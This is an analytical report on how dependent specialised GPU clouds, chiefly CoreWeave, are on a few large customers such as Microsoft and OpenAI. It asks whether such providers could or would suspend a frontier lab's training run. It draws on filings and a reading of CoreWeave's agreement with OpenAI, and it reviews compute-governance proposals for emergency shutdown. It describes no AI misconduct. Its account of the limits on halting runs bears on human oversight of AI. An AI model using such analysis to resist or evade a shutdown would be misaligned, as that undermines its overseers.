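# Customer concentration at specialised GPU clouds and their willingness to suspend a large AI lab's training run

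## What GPU clouds sell and what it would mean to suspend a training run

A GPU cloud, which the trade press also calls a neocloud, is a company that mainly rents out data-centre capacity built on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Its main customers are AI developers, who use the machines for training and inference. A training run is the computation that produces a model; it often lasts weeks or months and can occupy tens of thousands of processors. Inference is running a finished model for its users.

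Because a training run stops when its machines stop, some AI policy researchers have looked to the machines' owner as a possible check on a developer whose run has become dangerous or unlawful. A specialised GPU cloud is poorly placed to act as this check because a few customers may supply most of its income. Garfinkle (2025) reported from the prospectus of CoreWeave, the largest such company, that two customers brought in 77% of its revenue in 2024. Analysts call this customer concentration, meaning the share of a company's revenue, receivables or contracted future revenue that comes from its largest customers.

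### The companies

Hyperscalers are the very large general-purpose cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that these three together hold 65% of the world cloud market. Conventional computing services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue, and a hyperscaler that lost one AI customer would keep that revenue, whereas a GPU cloud would have to rely mostly on other AI customers, if it had enough of them.

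According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave grew from 10 data centres at the end of 2023 to 43 at the end of 2025, while its annual revenue rose from $229 million to $5.1 billion and it lost money throughout. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and is building data centres in New Jersey. The analyst firm ABI Research describes a multi-year Microsoft contract worth $19 billion as the basis of its financing, and Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs these companies rent out, holds a 9.3% stake, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Lambda was founded in 2012 and both sells and rents out hardware; *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025) lists start-ups and universities among its customers. Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* names Crusoe, CoreWeave and Lambda among the leading operators that build for AI work from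 the start.

Hyperscalers compete with GPU clouds but, as in the Microsoft contract, also rent from them, sometimes to serve their own customers who develop AI. In those cases the GPU cloud's customer is the hyperscaler, and the laboratory training the model may have no contract with the owner of the machines.

### How a large deal works

Small users can rent processors by the hour and pay for what they use. A large laboratory reserves capacity years ahead, often in buildings not yet built. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had a little over 850 megawatts of power in operation and contracts for about 3,100.

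Such a deal consists of a master services agreement, which sets general terms such as liability, confidentiality, suspension and termination, and separate order forms, which fix the quantities, dates and prices. CoreWeave has filed two of its master agreements with the US securities regulator, so outsiders can read most of them. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, dated May 2025, includes as an attachment an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses CoreWeave prohibits. Its agreement with Meta has the same structure. Under the OpenAI agreement, the terms of the order forms are confidential, and an order form prevails where it conflicts with the master agreement. Someone who reads only the master agreement therefore can't tell whether an order form overrides any of its terms.

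Customers add order forms as their needs grow. In March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a first contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, covering both training and services to OpenAI's users. As part of the deal, OpenAI was to receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock. An expansion of up to $4 billion followed in May, and in September CoreWeave (2025) announced another of up to $6.5 billion, which took the total to about $22.4 billion. The September expansion was a new order form under the existing master agreement, with payments running to the end of May 2031, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave Secures Major Cloud Deal with OpenAI* (2025).

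The customer rents reserved bare metal, which means physical computers that no one else may use and whose software the customer runs and controls. CoreWeave supplies the equipment, staff and maintenance, while OpenAI alone is responsible for the environment it sets up on top. The provider controls the power and the network but can see much less of the work itself.

Customers usually sign take-or-pay contracts, which commit them to pay for the reserved capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's committed contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025, weighted by size. Contracts this long create a large backlog of contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned (CoreWeave's own figure also includes some other revenue it expects under its contracts). By the third quarter of 2026 the backlog was about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168%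 as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is roughly ten times the revenue the company expected for all of 2026. The promised payments also help CoreWeave borrow money for the machines, so its lenders have an interest in whether the machines stay on.

### Four different refusals

A cloud company "cutting off" an AI laboratory could mean any of four acts, which differ in what happens to the run in progress and who makes the decision.

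The mildest option is to decline a new order. Both parties have to sign an order form, and nothing in the published text of the OpenAI agreement obliges CoreWeave to sign another for more capacity. A provider that declines gives up future revenue but breaks no promise, and the current training run continues. Declining might delay the next run if capacity is scarce enough, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work across several other providers or several countries.

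Suspension is a temporary halt to a customer's access while the contract stays in force. It would stop a training run midway, though a bare-metal provider suspends access to machines rather than the run itself. If the provider knows which machines the run is using, it can presumably withdraw only those. Otherwise it has to withdraw the whole reservation, which could also take down a product if the lab runs one on the same reservation. OpenAI bought its CoreWeave capacity partly to serve its users, and CoreWeave advertises that customers can move capacity between training and inference.

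Termination ends the contract itself and would probably be slower than suspension. Under the OpenAI agreement, either party may terminate if the other becomes insolvent or fails to cure a material breach after written notice. CoreWeave has blacked out the number of days' notice in the filed copy. Even then, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the service through a transition period, at OpenAI's expense. A training run could well finish in that time, so termination is a poor way to stop one in an emergency.

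The remaining act is obedience to a government order. The OpenAI agreement lets CoreWeave suspend access where a law-enforcement order or an injunction expressly requires it, or where a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. In these cases, someone other than CoreWeave has made the decision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a recent example one level down the supply chain, at an AI laboratory. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied, and because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Compliance of this kind is weak evidence of what a company would do unprompted, so a cloud provider's obedience to a court should not be taken as a sign that it polices its customers.

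The hard case is suspension on the provider's own judgment, with no order in hand and a customer that objects.

### Where the idea of the provider as a check comes from

The case for giving cloud companies a part in AI oversight goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Two of its authors had already proposed that cloud companies check the identity of large customers, as banks do. The 2024 paper extended this to a general role for "compute providers", the firms that supply computing power for AI. It starts from the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place. Few firms can afford to build such facilities, so developers rent. Chips are also easier to find, count and withhold than data or ideas. A regulator that works through the few firms with enough chips can therefore reach every frontier developer without burdening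 smaller ones.

Heim and colleagues gave the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects the model and the developer's secrets from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much computing power, most of which it already collects for billing. As a verifier, it checks identities and claims, for instance whether a customer that reported several small training runs is carrying out one large one. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off access for customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues compared this to older arrangements in which private firms do part of the state's work, such as airlines checking passengers' identities and denying boarding, or banks keeping records and acting to stop illicit payments.

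Most of the paper is about helping regulators, but a short passage on enforcement describes how providers could act without waiting for a law. They could add conditions on safe AI development to their existing terms of service and "autonomously enforce compliance". The sanctions Heim and colleagues had in mind ranged from fines and reduced capacity to a complete cut-off with a report to the authorities. The idea that a GPU cloud might suspend a training run it considers unsafe comes from this passage.

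The paper rates revoking a customer's access as technically "highly feasible", since providers control their own hardware and already do this. It rates acting against one particular model as not currently possible unless the provider can look at the customer's code or data. It describes its proposal as a conceptual model, not a finished policy.

The comparison with banks is questionable here. A bank that freezes one account has many others. Heim and colleagues likewise described a provider that typically serves several AI firms and a wide range of other users. That description fits the hyperscalers, which the leading laboratories of early 2024 mostly used, but it poorly fits a company that gets three-quarters of its revenue from two customers. Such a company may have every technical means of enforcement and still depend heavily on the customer it would have to suspend.

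Most later proposals still rely on providers for enforcement, but make it a legal duty rather than a matter of discretion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would require providers to refuse service to developers without a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require them to deny large amounts of computing power to any user whose identity and plans had not been verified. Other proposals address emergencies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls for authorities to have the capacity for rapid shutdown, and describes this as fairly simple while the AI system is still confined to data centres. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) would have providers suspend or restrict access to hardware when humans have lost control of a model.

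California's SB 1047 would have required both AI developers and operators of computing clusters to be capable of a full shutdown, including of training, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, shutdown orders would go to companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only rents out the machines falls outside that definition, although the bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to revise the definition every year. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none in force that covers the servers a deployed system runs on, the processors or the power supply. He proposes an emergency authority to order a halt at that level.

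The idea also has critics. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that identity checks by cloud companies would clash with privacy rules, and expresses doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. This objection is strongest against attempts to control the use of finished models. A laboratory training a new frontier model still needs a very large cluster, so the cluster's owner remains a possible point of control.

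### The questions in order

Whether a given provider could and would suspend a given run breaks down into having the right to do it, having grounds to, and being able to afford it. A provider can easily have one of these without the others. Someone who has to judge a real case, whether as an analyst, a lender, a regulator or a safety researcher, can take it in this order:

1. How dependent is the provider on this customer? If the customer is one of hundreds, much of the difficulty goes away.
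2. Does the contract permit a suspension for the reason in question? A provider without the right can still pull the plug, but it is then the party in breach.
3. What can the provider know about the run? A right to act on dangerous use is worth little to a company that cannot see the use.
4. What do its lenders require? They may have lent against this very contract, and they may be able to demand repayment if the customer's payments stop.
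5. What would the suspension cost, and who would bear it? The answer depends on how long it lasts, on whether the customer leaves, and on whether anyone else would rent the machines.

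## Measuring how much a provider depends on its largest customers

Under US accounting rules, a public company must report each customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, along with that customer's share. It doesn't have to name the customer, and it counts companies under common control as one customer. For a GPU cloud, these disclosures in the notes to the accounts are usually the best public evidence of how much it depends on its largest customers, but they are easy to misread. CoreWeave is a good example because its mix of customers has changed so quickly.

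### CoreWeave's disclosed shares

CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that three customers supplied 73% of its revenue in 2023 and that two supplied 77% in 2024. It named Microsoft as the largest in both years, with 35% and then 62% of revenue. In its risk factors, it warned that losing a top customer, or a sharp drop in one's spending, would harm the business. It listed Microsoft's willingness to fulfil its contracts as a separate concern.

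CoreWeave identifies its largest customers by letter instead of name in its quarterly reports. According to its *Form 10-Q* for the first quarter of 2026, Customer A supplied 45% of revenue and Customer B 20%. A year earlier, A had supplied 72% and no other customer had reached 10%. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) takes the figures for the next two quarters from the later filings. In the second quarter, A supplied 36%, B 26% and a Customer C 10%. In the third, B overtook A, with 30% against 24%, and C fell below 10%.

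CoreWeave notes under each table that a letter may stand for a different customer than in an earlier period. It also reports shares for the first nine months of 2026, which allow a check on whether a letter still stands for the same customer. Sean therefore seems too cautious in concluding that the letters can't be followed over time, so that the customer with 67% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 need not be the one with 24% a year later.

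Multiplying each quarter's revenue by A's share gives about $935 million, $927 million and $879 million. These add up to 33% of nine-month revenue, which matches the share CoreWeave reports for A over that period. The same calculation for B gives $416 million, $670 million and $1,098 million, or 26% of nine-month revenue, which also matches the reported share. If CoreWeave had swapped the two letters between the June and September quarters, the nine-month shares would have been about 36% and 24%. So A and B were almost certainly the same two companies throughout the first nine months of 2026.

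The evidence that A is the same customer in 2025 and 2026 is a little weaker. A's share of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 comes to about $915 million, very close to what A paid in each quarter of 2026, and the simplest explanation is one customer with a steady bill. If so, A is almost certainly Microsoft, because A supplied 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and no customer but Microsoft had supplied more than about 15% in 2024.

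A supplied 70% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* reports revenue of $5.1 billion for the full year. If A's share in the fourth quarter was similar to its share in the third, it supplied about 69% of the year's revenue. Microsoft's share would then have risen from 35% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and roughly 69% in 2025, before falling to 33% in the first nine months of 2026.

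### Putting concentration into one number

"Top two customers" and "largest customer" are awkward to compare over time, since the first ignores how unequal the two are and the second ignores everyone else. The Herfindahl index, which economists normally use for the concentration of markets, takes in every customer. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A company with a single customer scores 10,000, and one with thousands of tiny customers scores close to zero. Because the shares are squared, large customers raise the score most. One customer with a 60% share adds 3,600 points, while six with 10% each add 600 in total.

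The disclosures leave out customers below 10%, so the index can only be given as a range. In the first quarter of 2025, A's 72% contributes 5,184. The other 28% came from an unknown number of customers, each below 10%. They add almost nothing if there were very many of them, and about 264 if there were as few as possible (two just under 10% and one at about 8%). The index was therefore between 5,184 and about 5,450. For the first quarter of 2026, the two disclosed customers contribute 2,025 and 400, and the remaining 35% adds at most 325, so the index was between 2,425 and 2,750.

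Dividing 10,000 by the index turns it into something easier to picture, namely the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same concentration.

| Period | CoreWeave's revenue | Customers at 10% or more | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 62%, 15% | 4,069–4,280 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Q1 2025 | $982 million | 72% | 5,184–5,450 | 1.8–1.9 |
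| Q3 2025 | $1,365 million | 67% | 4,489–4,800 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Q1 2026 | $2,078 million | 45%, 20% | 2,425–2,750 | 3.6–4.1 |
| Q2 2026 | $2,575 million | 36%, 26%, 10% | 2,072–2,340 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Q3 2026 | $3,661 million | 30%, 24% | 1,476–1,910 | 5.2–6.8 |

In early 2025 CoreWeave was about as concentrated as a company with two equal-sized customers, and by the autumn of 2026 it was closer to a company with six. CoreWeave rounds its customers' shares to whole percentages, so the ends of each range are slightly imprecise, but the fall in concentration is far too large for rounding to explain.

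US competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That threshold concerns sellers who might raise prices, and there is no reason to expect it to mark the point at which a supplier becomes too dependent on a customer to act against it. The index is useful for tracking one company over time or comparing it with a similar one.

The 10% threshold also rises with the provider's revenue, from $98 million a quarter in early 2025 to $366 million by the third quarter of 2026. Customer C paid about $258 million in the second quarter of 2026, enough to appear in the table. It could have paid $100 million more in the third quarter and still dropped out. A customer's disappearance from the table is therefore poor evidence that it has become less important.

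### Why the shares fell

On the dollar figures above, the shares fell because CoreWeave's revenue from other customers grew, not because Microsoft was leaving. A paid about $915 million in the third quarter of 2025 and about $879 million in the third quarter of 2026, while CoreWeave's revenue rose by $2.3 billion. B's share was below 10% a year earlier, which means it paid less than $137 million, so B alone accounts for at least $960 million of the rise.

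Sean notes, citing the September filing, that about 90% of the increase came from existing customers. So most of the broadening so far has come from customers who had already signed and were now taking delivery or buying more.

CoreWeave's management describes a broader customer base. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator listed new or growing customers outside the AI labs, including the equipment maker Caterpillar, the trading firms IMC and Flow Traders, and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. He did not say what share of CoreWeave's business any of them represents.

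CoreWeave's managed inference service, in which it runs models on a customer's behalf, appeals to smaller buyers. It may matter in time, but it has had almost nothing to do with the fall in the index. Annualised bookings for the service had grown from $1 million to more than $100 million within a few months, and CoreWeave expected at least $250 million by the end of 2026. That would be a little over 1% of the $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion a year it expected the whole company to be earning by then.

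CoreWeave's customer concentration, measured as a share of revenue, is therefore falling quickly. But it is falling from a peak, since Microsoft's share nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the sums at stake with each large customer have not fallen. In early 2025 the largest customer paid about $707 million a quarter; by the autumn of 2026 the two largest together paid nearly $2 billion. A provider with 30% of its revenue at risk is clearly freer to act than one with 72% at risk, but customer B's quarterly bill was still about five times CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

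### Receivables and prepayments

Revenue shares show how much of a past period's revenue came from each customer. Shares of receivables, the invoices that customers have not yet paid, can be quite different. At the end of March 2026, customers owed CoreWeave $2.1 billion. Customer A owed 39% of it, Customer B owed 17%, and Customer C, which supplied less than 10% of the quarter's revenue, owed 22%.

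Customer C had about $466 million in unpaid invoices, although it had generated less than $208 million of revenue in the quarter. Late payment could explain this, but CoreWeave also sends some invoices before it delivers the service, and it seems more likely that it had billed C in advance for capacity that was about to come online. C accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the next quarter, assuming CoreWeave used the same letter for the same company. Receivables can therefore show that a customer is becoming important before revenue does.

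Receivables are also erratic. At the end of 2025, A owed about $2.2 billion, or 68% of the total. Three months later it owed about $830 million of a smaller total. A had presumably paid some large invoices, and nothing suggests that the relationship had changed. An analyst using A's December share would have found it about 1.7 times as dominant as one using its March share.

If a provider suspends a customer's service, the customer can immediately withhold the receivable, which is the money it already owes the provider. This matters in the first weeks of a dispute, before anyone has argued about the remaining years of the contract.

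Prepayments make a provider less dependent on a customer, because a customer that has already paid has less to withhold. However, that customer also has a stronger grievance if the provider suspends its service. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had billed or collected $7.5 billion for services it had not yet delivered, more than nine months of revenue at the rate of the time. It does not break this sum down by customer.

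A provider depends more on a customer when it needs that customer's next prepayment to fund construction. In November 2026 CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, according to Dina. Its planned capital spending for the year was $37 billion to $39 billion. A customer negotiating a large deposit may have more influence over the provider than its share of last quarter's revenue suggests, and that influence would not appear in any published table.

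### Shares of the backlog

Backlog measures future revenue. The strict accounting version, remaining performance obligations, is the value of what a company has contracted to deliver but has not yet delivered. CoreWeave reduces this figure by its own estimates of service credits, late delivery, and capacity it has the right to resell to someone else. CoreWeave's own backlog figure includes extra revenue that depends on the company delivering the capacity, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*.

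The two measures are usually close. CoreWeave's remaining performance obligations rose from $15.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $60.7 billion a year later and $98.8 billion in March 2026. The company expected to earn 36% of the March figure within two years, 39% in the two years after that, and the rest by the end of the seventh year.

In November 2025, CoreWeave looked far more dependent on its largest customer by revenue than by backlog. One customer had supplied 67% of the third quarter's revenue. On the earnings call, according to the summary in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management told investors that no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year. The two figures differed because CoreWeave had signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta during 2025, which entered the backlog on signature but brought in little revenue until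 the machines were running.

A customer's share of the backlog is therefore a forecast of its share of revenue. In this case the forecast was good, since the largest customer supplied 30% of revenue a year later. How fast backlog turns into revenue depends on construction. In June 2026, CoreWeave had begun delivery on contracts that made up a little over half of the backlog, and it expected that share to pass two thirds by the end of the year.

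The 35% figure, however, limits only the largest customer's share, not the combined share of the top two or three. Three customers with 35%, 35% and 30% would satisfy it while making up the entire backlog, for an index of 3,350. The figure is also old. The backlog was $55.6 billion when it came out, and Dina puts it at $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $104 billion in June. More than half of today's backlog has been added since the figure came out, and a single very large contract could have pushed a customer back above 35%.

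Contract values in press releases are also an unreliable basis for calculating each customer's share of the backlog. OpenAI's three orders from CoreWeave add up to about $22.4 billion, which would have been 40% of the November 2025 backlog, above the stated ceiling. The gap is probably because the announced values were maximums and CoreWeave had already earned part of the money.

In May 2026 CoreWeave gave investors a different breakdown of its backlog, by credit quality. Less than 30% of the roughly $99 billion backlog, or under $30 billion, came from AI companies and labs without an investment-grade rating, which rating agencies give to borrowers they judge unlikely to default. Lenders care about this share because it bears on whether the customers will pay. It can't replace a measure of concentration, because it doesn't show how many customers are in each group.

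Revenue and receivables are the measures to use in judging whether CoreWeave could get through a quarter in which one customer stopped paying. The backlog matters more in judging whether it could afford to lose that customer for good, because most of a large customer's value lies in the remaining years of its contract.

### Microsoft, Meta and the labs behind them

Microsoft was CoreWeave's dominant customer in 2024, and more than 70% of the company's May 2026 backlog came from customers outside the group of AI companies and labs with weaker credit. Commentators often describe GPU clouds as dependent on "a few AI labs", but going by who pays the bills, that was wrong for CoreWeave in 2024 and is at best half right now. Meta, another large customer, is harder to place because it is a rich, established company that also trains its own models.

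Some of the customers identified only by letter can be matched to names. CoreWeave's notes describe an unnamed "strategic customer" that signed a commercial agreement in March 2025 and received nine million shares worth $350 million. The date and value match the stock that came with OpenAI's first contract, so the customer is OpenAI.

Customer B's identity is less certain, and it could just as well be Meta as OpenAI. OpenAI's $22.4 billion, spread evenly over five years, would come to about $1.1 billion a quarter, which is almost exactly what B paid in the third quarter of 2026. But providers do not deliver capacity evenly, and customers may not take up the full amount.

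A harder problem is that the company paying for the machines may not be the one using them. Bankers handle a similar problem by "looking through" a borrower to the business whose income will repay the loan. In June 2023 CNBC reported, citing a person familiar with the deal, that Microsoft had signed with CoreWeave to make sure OpenAI would have enough computing power. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google's cloud business was to take capacity from CoreWeave and sell it on to OpenAI.

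OpenAI may thus have had access to CoreWeave's machines in three ways, only one of which involved a contract between the two companies. Neither news report established how much of the capacity was for OpenAI, and Microsoft has many uses for GPUs itself.

The uncertainty affects the index substantially. The following figures assume that B is OpenAI and A is Microsoft. If Microsoft used all of its CoreWeave capacity itself, the two customers would contribute 1,476 points in the third quarter of 2026. If half of Microsoft's capacity served OpenAI, OpenAI's use would account for 42% of CoreWeave's revenue and Microsoft's for 12%, and the contribution would rise to 1,908. If all of it did, OpenAI's use would account for 54%, and the contribution would be 2,916. This last case is extreme and probably false, but it would put CoreWeave back above its level of early 2026 and reverse much of the apparent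 fall in concentration.

A lender worried about payment should normally count customers by payer, because Microsoft owes CoreWeave its fees under its own contract, whatever happens to OpenAI. A safety researcher who wants to know how many developers' training runs depend on the provider should count by user.

Whether a provider would suspend a run usually depends more on who pays for the machines than on who uses them, even when the user is the one causing alarm. If CoreWeave cut off machines that Microsoft rents and OpenAI uses, its dispute would be with Microsoft, and it would risk all the revenue it gets from Microsoft, including for work unrelated to the run. OpenAI's direct contract with CoreWeave might also be at risk, so suspending one run could jeopardise revenue from two large customers.

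However, a hyperscaler that rents machines from a GPU cloud on a lab's behalf has its own customer relationship with the lab and is much better able to survive a dispute with it. A worried GPU cloud could raise its concern with the hyperscaler and leave the decision to it. A GPU cloud that rents directly to a lab has no intermediary to turn to.

### Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe

Nebius uses the same 10% threshold. Its largest customer supplied 33% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, slightly more than CoreWeave's largest. That share alone puts only loose bounds on Nebius's Herfindahl index. If all the other customers were tiny, the index would be 1,089, lower than CoreWeave's. It would be 3,268, far higher than CoreWeave's, if two other customers also supplied 33% each and a fourth supplied 1%.

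The largest customer's share is nearly the same at CoreWeave and Nebius this autumn, but the two could look very different in a year. CoreWeave's has fallen a long way to reach 30%. Nebius is at an earlier stage, with a $19 billion Microsoft contract and a first contract with Meta, announced in November 2025, worth about $3 billion over five years. If Nebius delivers capacity to Microsoft faster than it adds other business, Microsoft's share will rise, as it did at CoreWeave between 2023 and 2024.

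Lambda long sold mainly to smaller users, and a provider with such customers could lose any one of them without much trouble. In November 2025 it announced a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft. Calculating Microsoft's share of Lambda's revenue from a multi-year contract requires a delivery schedule, but an order of that size would make Lambda much more dependent on a single customer.

Crusoe is private, so it does not have to disclose its large customers. Its best-known project is a data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, where Crusoe develops the site, Oracle takes the space and runs the cloud service, and OpenAI uses the computing power. In this arrangement Crusoe is closer to a landlord than to a cloud provider. It depends heavily on Oracle as a tenant, and its relationship with OpenAI runs through Oracle. Abilene does not represent the whole company, because Crusoe also runs its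 own GPU cloud with other customers.

| Provider | Largest customer's share of revenue | Next largest | Large customers known by name | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 30% (Q3 2026) | 24%; all others under 10% | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | Falling since early 2025 |
| Nebius | 33% (Q3 2026) | Not established | Microsoft, Meta | Not established; could rise as Microsoft's capacity comes online |
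| Lambda | Not established | Not established | Microsoft | Not established |
| Crusoe | Not established | Not established | Oracle, with OpenAI as the user | Not established |

The same few customers appear repeatedly in the table. Microsoft rents from three of the four companies, and OpenAI uses machines at two or more of them, directly or through another company. The providers are therefore less independent of one another than they look. A GPU cloud that angered Microsoft could not count on replacing it with another large buyer, because in several cases that buyer is also Microsoft.

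Strong demand for GPUs reduces this dependence for now. CoreWeave told investors in August 2026 that several customers were competing for each GPU it brought online, and *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) likewise reported its claim that near-term capacity was effectively sold out. A provider with customers waiting is less dependent on any one customer than its revenue shares imply, provided that the waiting customers want the same machines in the same place and can pay as much for them. Concentration figures do not capture this, so a 30% share can indicate less dependence when others are queuing for the capacity than it would in a glut.

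## Reading the customer contract for a right to suspend

CoreWeave signed a master services agreement with OpenAI in May 2025, when one customer (almost certainly Microsoft) still supplied most of CoreWeave's revenue. Section 2(d) bars CoreWeave from suspending OpenAI's access "at any time for any reason" except in a few listed cases. These do not include CoreWeave judging that the customer is doing something dangerous or even illegal.

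New York law governs the agreement. CoreWeave blacked out most of the time limits and sums in the copy it filed. It listed the six exhibits, including the acceptable use policy, but did not publish their text. A confidential order form could override any of the published terms.

### The exceptions in section 2(d)

CoreWeave may suspend to comply with a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction, but only if it expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend. An order requiring only OpenAI to stop training would not be enough, nor would an informal police request. A private party could also trigger the right to suspend by persuading a court to issue such an injunction against CoreWeave.

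A binding demand from a regulator also permits a suspension if the regulator has authority over CoreWeave or one of its affiliates. An agency that regulates AI developers but not data centres might lack that authority, and a letter expressing concern is not a binding demand. For both orders and demands, CoreWeave may suspend only as far and for as long as compliance requires.

Section 2(d) doesn't mention duties that come directly from a statute. If a legislature required cloud companies to cut off any unlicensed developer without waiting for an order, CoreWeave would have a legal duty to suspend but no exception that clearly allowed it to. It could point to its promise elsewhere in the agreement to obey all applicable laws, and courts don't normally enforce a promise to break the law. But section 4(a) lists "applicable law or regulation" as a reason for CoreWeave to access OpenAI's data,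 so the drafters may have left those words out of section 2(d) on purpose.

The contract allows planned outages if both parties agree. Routine maintenance requires at least five business days' notice, and critical planned maintenance requires at least 24 hours' notice. Unplanned emergency maintenance is not an exception.

Force majeure covers natural disasters, war, pandemics, power and internet outages, government restrictions and similar unforeseeable events that CoreWeave can neither control nor reasonably work around. Its own decision to switch off the machines would not qualify, however good the reason. If the interruption lasts 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and recover any prepayment for services not yet delivered.

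The two remaining cases are a request from OpenAI itself and non-payment under section 11(a).

CoreWeave also has duties during a suspension, as far as the law allows. It must notify OpenAI as soon as it learns of a cause for suspension, share what it knows, and cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to reduce the problem. It must use best efforts to restore service and keep the interruption as short as possible. If the cause is a court or law-enforcement order, it must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order. So if a court ordered CoreWeave to halt a dangerous run, CoreWeave could comply, but it might also have to help OpenAI fight the order.

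### Who pays during a suspension

OpenAI owes no fees for services it doesn't receive during a suspension. Its take-or-pay commitment protects CoreWeave if OpenAI leaves the machines idle, but not if CoreWeave switches them off.

OpenAI must keep paying only when a court order or regulator's demand is "solely the result of" conduct by OpenAI that breaches the agreement. This test is hard to meet. A run could be dangerous without breaching the agreement. If the regulator also had other reasons, such as a new national-security policy, OpenAI could argue that its breach was not the sole cause. CoreWeave would then lose the fees even though it had to obey the order.

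### Non-payment and termination

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI on its own initiative only for non-payment. The fees must be due, not disputed in good faith, and still unpaid after CoreWeave has given notice and a further period has passed. OpenAI can therefore keep its machines running if it has a plausible complaint about an invoice. It may not withhold money it owes to offset money CoreWeave owes it, which should make it harder for OpenAI to retaliate against a suspension by leaving old invoices unpaid.

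OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. The agreement contains no similar duty to warn CoreWeave about a training run that has become dangerous.

Before terminating, CoreWeave must give OpenAI notice of a material breach and time to cure it. OpenAI gets more time if it has started to fix the problem, is using best efforts and can finish within a set number of days. This extension doesn't apply to missed payments. Termination is followed by a transition period, which has a minimum length and which CoreWeave can end only with at least two weeks' notice. CoreWeave may resell the servers or set them up for someone else only after that period ends. It must then use best efforts to do so, because the proceeds reduce what OpenAI still owes. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to agree on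 what CoreWeave should do.

A change of owner would not by itself give CoreWeave more freedom. Either party may transfer the whole agreement to an affiliate or to a company that buys its business, and the new party would inherit the same restrictions. A more cautious owner would still need OpenAI's consent to change them.

### What the acceptable use policy can still do

Section 3(a) requires OpenAI to follow the acceptable use policy. Under the same section, a material violation of the order form, the maintenance policy, the two data agreements or the technical documentation automatically counts as a material breach of the agreement, but the section does not include the acceptable use policy in that list. CoreWeave needs a material breach to terminate.

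Despite the omission, CoreWeave could argue that a serious violation of the policy is a material breach under ordinary contract law, because OpenAI promised to follow the policy. CoreWeave could also argue that the policy is part of the "Documentation", which the agreement defines to include the documentation on the website where CoreWeave publishes the policy. That second argument would probably fail, since the agreement names the policy and the Documentation separately.

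Section 9(c) is a much bigger obstacle. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the policy, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is indemnification, and CoreWeave has no right to terminate "for such use". Another sentence preserves each party's right to terminate in accordance with the agreement's terms, but this presumably refers to other grounds, such as non-payment, because otherwise it would cancel the bar on terminating for such use.

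An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims by third parties. If someone sued CoreWeave over OpenAI's unlawful use of the machines, OpenAI would control the defence and pay the damages, and the agreement's liability caps would not apply. But an indemnity is useful only after somebody has sued, so it gives CoreWeave no way to prevent harm from a run still in progress.

CoreWeave has one more argument, because the exhibits to the OpenAI agreement prevail over the main text if the two conflict. The version of CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) on its website allows the company to suspend or terminate a customer if it determines, in its "good faith discretion", that the customer has violated the policy. If the version attached to the OpenAI agreement contains the same sentence, CoreWeave could claim that the exhibit overrides section 2(d).

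OpenAI would reply that section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and courts usually give such wording priority. CoreWeave's argument has some basis, because the ranking of documents does conflict with section 9(c). But the parties are unlikely to have written such an explicit ban and meant an attachment to cancel it.

CoreWeave also can't get around the ban by adding a rule against dangerous training to the policy on its website, because the OpenAI agreement refers to the policy "in the form attached", which fixes the text.

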